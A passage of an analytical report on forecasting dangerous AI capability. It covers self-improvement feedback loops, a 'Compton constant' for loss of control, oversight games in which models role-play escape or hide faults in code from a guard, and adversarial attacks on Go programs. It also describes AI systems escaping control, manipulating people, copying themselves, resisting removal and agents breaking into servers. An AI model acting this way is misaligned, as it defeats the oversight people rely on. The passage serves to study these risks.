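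A very small estimated probability is poor evidence of safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written the main safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. The paper objects that an estimate this small is much more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen.

The published analysis, by Giddings and Mangano, is more persuasive than the spoken number because it has several layers of argument. They argued that black holes from the collider would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth or the Sun long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or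 they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The analysis is wrong about the danger only if every layer is wrong. In the example above, adding a second, fully independent argument with the same chance of a flaw would cut the chance that both fail to one in a million, and the second term of the formula would fall from 10^-6 to 10^-9.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but no known mechanism links the pencil to a disaster, so dropping it and not dropping it look equally risky. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take calculated risks at face value, the estimate in the example is still about 10^-7, a hundred times the original.

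### Finding the critical point from below

Reactor builders can locate the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself while staying safely below it. They can find this limit much better than someone could find a rope's breaking point by testing ropes without ever breaking one.

A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Every chain eventually dies out if *k* is below 1, while the reaction grows by itself if *k* is above 1. The critical point is *k* = 1.

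Now put a steady source of neutrons inside a pile, as physicists called the early reactors, with *k* below 1. Each source neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on, so the pile multiplies the source by

M = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Multiplication M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

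1/M is easier to extrapolate than M, because it equals 1 − *k* and falls steadily to zero at the critical point, while M rises ever more steeply. Say a pile has a multiplication of 10 when it is 40 layers high and 20 when it is 45 layers high. Five layers have brought 1/M down from 0.10 to 0.05, so about five more should bring it to zero. The builders can therefore predict, without building any higher, that the pile will become critical near layer 50. In practice the plot of 1/M against the number of layers bends a little, so they add material in smaller steps as they get closer and redraw the line each time.

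Enrico Fermi's group worked this way. In 1941 and 1942 they built many piles too small to sustain a reaction, and used them to compare batches of graphite and uranium and ways of stacking the two. As they built the full pile at the University of Chicago, they measured the neutrons and plotted a quantity much like 1/M, adjusted for the pile's changing size. They used the plot to decide when to stop adding layers. They finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December 1942 with the control rods in place, and the next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out a little at a time until the reaction sustained itself.

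A property of fission also made the reaction easier to control. Less than 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some of them after many seconds, but just above the critical point the reaction can't grow without them. It therefore grows slowly enough for people to shut it down.

### AI that improves AI

AI research could also have a chain reaction, in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. The usual measure of its strength is a feedback parameter, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Software efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to get the same result.

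In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. That doubling of research input leads to *r* further doublings of efficiency. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling leads to one more and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. The doublings come faster and faster if *r* is above 1, and more and more slowly if it is below 1.

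Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the model as

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1 + *β*(*r* − 1)),

where *A* is software efficiency, *c* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For illustration they use central estimates by Chan and colleagues, 1.01 for *β* and 1.386 for *r*. With these values each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.6, and the whole infinite series adds up to only 19 months. Chan and colleagues take the infinity as a sign that the model has broken down by then, and don't offer it as a forecast.

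Humans still do much of the research, however, so *r* alone doesn't show whether the chain reaction has started. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities to get the strength of the loop as it is now:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio as *r*;
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
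- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and take the third quantity from the fitted relation between training compute and that index. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. For the product to reach 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

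Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The researchers think even this is very likely too high, because it relies on staff's reports of their own productivity.

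The strength of the loop would then be about 0.56. The reactor formula also applies here, at least if the three quantities stay constant. Outside inputs such as human researchers correspond to the neutron source, and the loop multiplies the progress they would produce alone by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. AI could therefore be making software improve more than twice as fast while the loop is still well below critical.

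The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. That estimate would put the return to research at about 2.1 if research effort still triples. The table shows the strength of the loop for each combination, with Chan and colleagues' 1.386 in the middle column.

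| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Return to research of 1 | Return of 1.386 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

Only the most extreme combination is above 1. But every figure in the table is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been growing. A fourfold gain is two doublings. If the last four of the 16 points had produced the entire second doubling, each would have been worth about 17 per cent, above the threshold of 15 per cent.

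There are also reasons to expect the loop to weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that help pick apples, following several observers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at half its maximum possible speed. Research may also come to depend on experiments that need scarce chips, however many AI researchers there are to plan them. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economics paper's nine authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

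### Where the comparison fails

Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to estimate the strength of the loop, track it over time and extrapolate to the point where it might reach 1. This is Fermi's plot applied to AI companies. They list data that companies could publish to make it possible, such as how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI models. The plot would be worth having, but its extrapolation would deserve much less trust than Fermi's.

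Fermi knew from well-tested physics what form the approach to criticality would take, and the 50th layer of graphite and uranium behaves much like the 40th. A new AI model may take over a kind of work that earlier models couldn't do, which would make the loop suddenly stronger than a line through the earlier points predicts. The AI version of M is also hard to measure. A physicist can compare a neutron count with the known strength of the source, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed this year without AI.

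The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether self-improvement has crossed its critical threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to compare how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. In this model, extra money, chips and staff speed up progress without changing the number, so a well-funded field can advance quickly while staying below the threshold. Growth also changes smoothly at the threshold, so a field that has just crossed it looks much like one just below it.

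Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to tell acceleration from steady growth. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows how often improvements used to arrive, which is much more than real observers see. If each improvement makes software 10 per cent more efficient and the feedback is as strong as Chan and colleagues estimate, this observer needs about 29 improvements to tell the two apart with a 5 per cent chance of error. By then software is about 15 times as efficient as at the start, and about two-thirds of the expected time to the explosion in the model has passed.

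Regulators would also have to decide whose loop to measure. In Burtsev's model, AI companies that are each below the threshold can be above it together, since they learn from one another's publications, tools and former employees. If two companies each had a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gained another 0.5 from the other's, each would be below the threshold of 1 on its own, but their combined number would be 1.1. An audit of one company would miss this, as it would miss Critch and Krueger's AI pollution.

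Delay may offer some protection, as it does in a reactor. An improvement has to pass through testing, training and release before it speeds up research. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and these steps take six months, the extra growth is at most 20 per cent every six months under Burtsev's formula, however much money a company spends. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay rules out infinite progress in finite time, though growth still accelerates. But companies are trying hard to shorten their delay, which, unlike the delay between neutrons in a reactor, is not fixed by physics.

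A loop stronger than 1 would not by itself make a system prepotent. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could improve rapidly at optimising software while remaining mediocre at everything else. People could also still switch the system off. And a system might become prepotent without such a loop, by copying itself or manipulating people. The feedback parameter matters for capacity oversight mainly because it affects how quickly estimates of sufficient computing power go out of date. If software improves in bursts, a developer below the regulator's threshold in January could have enough computing power by June.

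### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped find the flaw in the RHIC argument, wants AI companies to follow the atomic scientists' example more directly. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) describes his proposal that they calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the first bomb test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark said feeling good about their systems was not enough for companies. According to PC Gamer, he hopes a standard method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety. He puts the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 per cent.

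The precedent is less well supported than it sounds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives his figure as 3 × 10^-5, about a hundred times the newspaper's figure. The 1946 report contains neither probability. Its safety factor is a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and converting that into odds would also require judging how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

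Engels and colleagues get their own probabilities by fitting curves to the results of games in which one language model tries to outwit another that is guarding it. They model oversight of a superintelligent system as a series of these games. They acknowledge that a language model role-playing an escape is very different from a system that can carry one out.

Some critics go further and doubt that such a probability means anything, since there are no past superintelligent systems to count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection using the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials either when they warned against the launch that destroyed it. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and they can't avoid choosing when doing nothing is one of the options. This seems right as a defence of using probabilities,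 but it doesn't show that a company can calculate a good one.

The formula of Ord and colleagues gives a rough idea of how useful such a calculation would be. A company might calculate a one-in-a-million chance of losing control where Tegmark's method gives 90 per cent. If each argument has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, which may be too high, and the chance of losing control is 10 per cent when the argument is flawed, the company's figure becomes 8 per cent and Tegmark's becomes 26 per cent. This correction reduces the ratio between the two figures from 900,000 to about three. The assumed 10 per cent, which came from neither calculation, accounts for nearly all of the company's corrected figure and about a third of Tegmark's.

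So a regulator could learn little from the number at present. The argument behind it could be more useful, provided that outsiders can challenge it. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it, and a company with a product to release wants a low number. They recommend that one team argue for safety and another for danger, each criticising the other in turn, and that assessors check whether the method also correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. AI companies now have failures they can use for this check. OpenAI, for instance, could calculate the probability its method would have assigned in June 2026 to its agents breaking into another company's servers.

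## When one system outcompetes another: evidence from games

Games are a convenient place to start the experimental side of Direction 26, because computer programs can lose millions of them without anyone getting hurt. Critch and Krueger want researchers to measure the effects of processing speed, memory and parallelism (doing many calculations at once), and to repeat the measurements for different kinds of algorithm. The results will be relevant to prepotence only if they lead to the theory Critch and Krueger hope for, which would predict the winner without a contest.

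### From computing power to wins

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which only the difference between two ratings means anything. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the chance that the higher-rated player wins is

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance of winning. In games that allow draws, a draw counts as half a win.

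Jones (2021) used this scale in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* to relate computing power to success at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to join two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because a researcher can make it harder by enlarging the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, an algorithm that starts from random play and improves by playing against itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the limit on training compute rose from 10^12 FLOP on the smallest to 10^17 on the largest, which is a billionth of the 10^26 FLOP that a developer might use to train a large model. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and rated them using about 700 million matches.

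On every board, as compute increased, the best achievable rating at first stayed at the level of random play, then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, then levelled off at perfect play.

If one Hex program gets twice the training compute of another, its lead is 500 × 0.30 = 150 points, because doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The formula turns that lead into a 70 per cent chance of winning. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes that a simple game gives the same odds. In that game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times out of three.

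If ratings rise by *s* points for each tenfold increase in compute, the Elo formula becomes

P(win) = 1/(1 + (*C*₂/*C*₁)^*α*), with *α* = *s*/400,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two players' compute. Only the ratio between them matters. For Hex, *α* is about 1.25.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured the same exponent in Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters they can rotate. They rated 1,326 AlphaZero agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, even though a Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves and a Pentago player has as many as 288. They could not explain why Hex was so different, but the cause might be the game itself or the shape of the networks.

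| Compute advantage | Expected score in Hex | Expected score in Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 70% | 59% |
| 10 times | 95% | 78% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 93% |

To win 99 per cent of the points, a Hex program needs about 40 times its opponent's compute, and a Connect Four program needs more than 4,000 times. A researcher who measured only Connect Four and Pentago would find the same exponent in both and might reasonably take it for a general law. The researcher would then overestimate the compute needed to dominate at Hex by a factor of about a hundred.

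This matters well before any system is prepotent. Critch and Krueger suggest that two groups of people might sign a treaty under which neither may become relatively prepotent, meaning unstoppable by the other. Suppose the inspectors want neither side to have more than a 75 per cent chance of winning a contest. Under the Hex exponent, one side could have up to 2.4 times the other's compute, while under the Connect Four exponent it could have up to 7.4 times. To set a limit on compute, the inspectors would have to know which exponent applied to the contest between the two groups.

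Prediction works much better within a single game. Jones fitted the curve to small boards only, used it to predict results on larger ones, and found that the error shrank exponentially with each board added to the fit. Perfect play took about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. If that continued, an 11×11 board would need about 50 times as much as a 9×9 board. Programs improved smoothly, although Jones had wondered whether discovering some key insight would make them improve suddenly. These results are good evidence that researchers can use contests that need little compute to predict one that needs much more, at least when the game and the training algorithm stay the same.

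Jones also varied how long the programs searched before each move. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. A regulator who counts only training compute would therefore miss part of a system's strength, because a developer who stays below a limit on training compute can make up some of the difference by letting its system search for longer.

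### Where the fitted line bends

Steady improvement among small networks doesn't guarantee that larger ones will play better still. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a traditional African board game. Ratings first rose with network size, as in the other games, but then fell, and the largest networks played worse than smaller ones.

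The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings got higher ratings. Someone who had seen only the original agents could easily have mistaken their best rating for the highest any network could reach. Lower bounds on the compute needed for prepotence have the same weakness, because systems trained differently might need less.

Neumann and Gros explain the fall by how often each position comes up. In the games they studied, the *n*th most common position occurs roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, a pattern called Zipf's law that also describes word frequencies. Agents learn common positions better than rare ones. If each position uses a fixed amount of a network's capacity, a larger network learns more of the rare positions, and its performance improves as a power of its size.

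In most games, the common positions come early, when a good move matters a lot. But many different Oware matches end in the same few positions, so some late positions with little strategic importance are among the most common. The largest networks became better at these late positions and worse at the opening.

With a theory like this, researchers could tell from the structure of a game that they shouldn't extrapolate from small players. It is probably the closest thing so far to what Critch and Krueger want. But Neumann and Gros proposed it after seeing the ratings fall, and they know of no complete theory that explains scaling in reinforcement learning. Their earlier work also shows how hard it is to do without contests. They compared how the networks and a program that solves the game judged positions, and agreement with the solver poorly predicted how playing strength would grow.

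### Contests between unequal language models

Board games test one narrow skill, so they can't show how much general ability helps in a contest. The curves behind the Compton constant are an attempt to measure this. Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games between a guard and an opponent: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a game of hiding and finding faults in code, and a role-played escape. Each model got one Elo rating as guard and another as opponent in each game. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

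They expect strength at a particular game, *S*, to depend on general ability, *g*, like this:

- *S* = *S*₁ when *g* is below *g*₁, because the model is too weak to play at all;
- *S* = *S*₁ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂;
- *S* = *S*₂ when *g* is above *g*₂, because the game leaves nothing more to learn.

The first test of the curve was a counting game in which players add between 1 and 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 first wins. The models' ratings were flat, then rose, then levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy.

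The slope *m* converts general ability into strength at the game. If *m* is 0.5, a model with a 200-point lead in general ability has a 100-point lead at the game and wins 64 per cent of the time.

Greater general ability helped some players much more than others. In the debates, judges improved with general ability, while debaters hardly improved. In the role-played escape, it was also mostly the guards who improved. Both sides improved at Mafia, but the guards improved faster. The guard's opponent gained more only in the code game, though it started from a lower level. So which side gains more from greater intelligence depends on the rules, and Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight so that the overseer gains more.

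A rating is also weak evidence of which ability produced it. In the code game, the more capable models were no harder to catch. They won more often because their entries worked more often.

To estimate the uncertainty of each rating, Engels and colleagues recalculated it 200 times from random resamples of the results. They also let the data choose whether the curve needed its flat parts, using the Akaike information criterion,

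AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *L* is the probability that the fitted curve gives to the data. The lowest score wins, so each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

Neither step deals with the largest uncertainty, which is how models stronger than any tested would perform. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, but the paper's main results are for a gap of 400 points. At that gap, overseers are predicted to succeed 13.5 per cent of the time at Mafia, 51.7 per cent in debate (where a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time), 10.0 per cent in the code game and 9.4 per cent in the escape. These predictions extend the sloping lines and assume that they never flatten. If the overseers' line flattened first, oversight would succeed less often than predicted, and if their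 opponents' line did, it would succeed more often. The data contain almost no information about which is more likely.

### When faster learning wins

A rating describes a player at one moment. Critch and Krueger also consider players that are still learning, and ask when a contest in which one learns much faster than the other settles into an outcome that strongly favours the fast learner. They hope to combine the answer with computational models of human thinking to estimate what resources would let a system learn too quickly for society to adapt.

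Engineers already face a small version of this problem in generative adversarial networks. One neural network produces fake data, such as pictures of faces, while another learns to tell the fakes from real data. Training can go wrong if the second network gets too far ahead too early, so engineers may limit its computing steps. Critch and Krueger describe this balancing as something of an art.

Learning fast can also be a handicap. In 2003 the biologists Bergstrom and Lachmann studied mutualism, a partnership that benefits both species, and found that the species that evolves more slowly may get the larger share of the benefits. They named this the Red King effect, a play on the better-known Red Queen effect, in which the faster-evolving species does better.

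A small game shows how it can happen. Each animal is either generous or selfish towards a partner from the other species. Two generous partners get 2 points each, and two selfish partners get nothing. If only one is selfish, it gets 3 points and the generous partner gets 1. An animal therefore scores more on average by being generous when fewer than half of the other species are generous.

Suppose that four-fifths of each species are selfish at the start. Both species would do better by becoming generous, and the fast one changes first. Once more than half of the fast species is generous, the slow species does better by being selfish, so it goes back to that and ends up with 3 points for every 1 the fast species gets. But if four-fifths of each species are generous at the start, both do better at first by becoming selfish. The fast species gets there sooner, so it gets the 3 points.

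*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) presents a model in which, besides the starting point, rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could all move the advantage from one species to the other. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* applies the Red King idea to corals, which may keep the faster-evolving algae inside them on terms that favour the coral.

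The slow species wins for the same reason that a driver wins a game of chicken by throwing away the steering wheel. It can't change course, so the other side has to give way. This works only because a collision would hurt both sides.

A pure conflict creates no such pressure to give way, and changing slowly just makes a player predictable. Someone who keeps playing rock will lose to an opponent who quickly learns to play paper. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* reports that theorists who extended the Red King model to antagonistic relationships found that faster evolution was always an advantage, though in the paper's own numerical examples either predator or prey can get ahead. A slow player's best protection is a strategy with no weakness to discover, such as choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability.

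Human institutions learn slowly, so the Red King effect might help them against AI systems that need something from people, such as electricity, customers or legal permission. It would help much less against a system that could get what it needed without anyone's consent. The biological models also assume that each species responds only to its present payoffs, whereas an AI system that planned ahead might refuse to adapt and wait for people to give way.

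### Weak players that beat strong ones

A Go program does not learn from its defeats once its developer has finished training it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an opponent against fixed versions of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They let the opponent examine how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position.

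The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was trained with less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the opponent won 72 per cent of the games. Yet it was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

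No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo assumes that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The opponent's 97 per cent win rate puts it about 600 points above KataGo, and KataGo is far above any amateur, yet the amateurs beat the opponent. Compute was also a poor guide to the results. With 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, the opponent should have won about 8 per cent of games by the Hex exponent, or 25 per cent by the Connect Four exponent.

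Jones had also worried about transitivity, and checked the Hex results by playing every program against a single top program, which gave much the same curves. But those programs had all learned by playing against themselves, and none had trained to beat a particular rival. Elo ratings seem to work within a family of similar players but can fail badly for a player outside it.

One might expect KataGo's weakness to be easy to fix, since people can learn to avoid the mistake without difficulty. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

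- KataGo's developer had added examples of the losing positions to its training. The improved program beat the original attacker, but a new attacker won 91 per cent of games against the version of December 2023, using a different trick and 6 per cent as much compute. Another beat the version of May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even with a very deep search.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to any earlier attacker. Then a new one, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, won 81 per cent of games at a moderate depth of search.
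- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. It lost to the same kind of attack.

The defences did help somewhat, particularly when the defender searched more deeply, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

The Go results show that a player can win without being strong overall if its opponent makes the same mistake every time. If humanity has such weaknesses, a system could beat it with much less compute than it would need to match humanity's overall strength. This weakens the case for a regulator to estimate that threshold from how strength grows with compute and exempt small developers who fall below it.

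Games also offer some hope. Human experts learned to exploit a weakness in several superhuman programs and beat them without a computer's help. People might likewise find a weakness in an AI system that is stronger than they are. They even have an advantage, because developers can practise against a copy of the system, while no system can practise against a copy of human society. But people would have to find the weakness before they needed to use it, and a system that goes on learning after deployment might lose it.

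### What a board game leaves out

A Hex program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move per turn. It can't buy more computers during the game or win over its opponent's friends. Board games therefore rule out replication speed and social manipulation, two of the routes to prepotence that Critch and Krueger describe. Mafia and the debates test social manipulation a little, but none of these games lets a player copy itself or acquire more computers.

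The rules of a game restrict people as well as AI systems. A human who is losing at Go can't change the rules or switch off the other player, and outside the game, those may be humanity's best options. So it is hard to tell whether games overstate or understate the advantage an AI system would have over people in the real world.

Board games also have a highest possible level of play. Jones's fitted curve reaches perfect play in 9×9 Hex at about 10^16 FLOP, and training beyond that brings no improvement. Some areas of real-world competition may have similar limits, and where humans are already close to them, a more intelligent system would gain little. Nobody knows how common those areas are.

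A rating gives the chance of winning one game, but control of the planet may depend on a long series of contests. If people have a 5 per cent chance of stopping a system each time they try, and get 50 independent attempts, their chance of succeeding at least once is 92 per cent. If every attempt would fail for the same reason, 50 attempts are no better than one. If the system needs to win only once, more contests improve its chances instead.

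Games are much more useful for refuting general claims than for estimating quantities. KataGo's defeats showed that a superhuman player can lose to a mediocre one, but researchers can't learn from Hex how much compute a system needs to overpower a society. They can get closer to an answer by making the games more realistic, letting players bargain, acquire resources and deceive, but this also makes the experiments less safe.

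### Selecting for dominance

Critch and Krueger warn that experiments on relative prepotence might select for systems with general tendencies that lead to prepotence over everyone. Researchers who train many systems in competition and keep the winners are selecting for whatever traits win. In Hex, the winning trait is knowledge of Hex, which is useless for anything else. In an open-ended contest, it might be a habit of gathering resources, misleading rivals or resisting removal, and a system could use any of these outside the experiment.

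Most of the experiments so far carry little of this risk. The board-game networks can only play, and what KataGo's attackers learned doesn't even work against amateurs. Engels and colleagues used general-purpose models but only instructed them to play, without training them on the results. They say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but that they could not do it across the range they studied because many of the models were proprietary. That training would also have created the selection pressure that Critch and Krueger fear.

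The obvious precaution is to train only narrow systems to win and to study general ones without further training. The drawback is that a general system nobody has trained for a contest may do much worse than one whose developer wants it to win. Matches between ordinary Go programs had given little sign of KataGo's weakness, and Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent to exploit KataGo.

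## Predicting a capability before training the system that has it

A large language model costs too much to train twice, so developers experiment on small models and use the results to predict how the large one will turn out. This comes close to meeting Direction 26, because the prediction concerns a general-purpose system, starts from the developer's compute, and can be made without building the large system. But the quantity developers predict best is of little use to a regulator.

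### Extending the curve

That quantity is the model's *loss*. A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among *e*², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens, and researchers call this number of tokens the model's *perplexity*.

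Loss falls as training compute rises, and over a wide range it follows a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates performance to resources:

L(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*.

Here *C* is training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A developer who wants to know how well a large model will do at some task proceeds like this:

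1. Train several small models by the same method with different amounts of compute.
2. Fit the formula to their losses.
3. Extend the curve to the compute planned for the large model and read off its loss.
4. Convert the loss into a success rate at the task.

Suppose that models trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP have losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, which is four-fifths as much. If every further tenfold increase in compute brings four-fifths of the previous improvement, the loss will be 1.96 at 10^26 FLOP and will never go below 1.70. An error of only 0.01 in the third loss would change the prediction for 10^26 FLOP by much more, since a third loss of 2.33 would give 1.87 instead of 1.96. Developers therefore fit the curve to many more than three models.

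The formula also hides some choices. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that researchers use most,

L(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *e* is a constant that plays the part of *c*. The version with compute alone works only if the developer divides compute between size and text in a consistent way.

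Developers can predict a model's loss fairly reliably as long as the training method stays the same, but they can't reliably predict from the loss how well the model will do at a task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same mix of data had similar abilities when they had the same loss, whatever their size and even when the researchers randomised their design. But the curve from loss to ability varied greatly between tasks, and sometimes ability got worse as loss improved. In the example above, the small models show that curve only at losses of 2.34 and higher, while the developer needs to know what happens at 1.96.

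### The prediction of GPT-4

The best-known success of this method is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

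OpenAI also tried to predict a skill. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model solves one by writing a program that passes some tests. OpenAI assumed that

average of −ln(pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*),

and fitted the constants to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. They were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

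The skill prediction covered a tenth of the range of the loss prediction. It also left out the problems a regulator would care about most. The formula takes the logarithm of the success rate, which is infinite when the rate is zero, so it can use only problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts.

Extrapolating from previous models would have wrongly predicted GPT-4's performance on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise given the odds when the outcome suggests otherwise. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

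### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of cases that look even less predictable. The paper defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and multiplying small numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then scored well above zero.

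Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the apparent jump in its ability became a smooth improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing strict enough scoring methods.

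The two groups disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, and that loss on some of their tasks was already improving while success stayed near zero. The remaining dispute is over which score to worry about, the gradual one or the all-or-nothing one.

If a task has 32 independent steps and a single mistake ruins the attempt, a system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*^32.

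| Success at each step | Success at a task of 8 steps | Success at a task of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 72% |

When the system's success rate at each step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, its success rate at the whole task rises from about 3 to about 52 per cent. A plot of only the last column would show a jump, although nothing sudden happened inside the system.

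Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right that a jump in the score need not come from a jump in the underlying ability. But if the 32 steps are an attack on a hospital's computers that does harm only when every step succeeds, the chance of harm jumps along with the score. Even a low success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At 3.4 per cent per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

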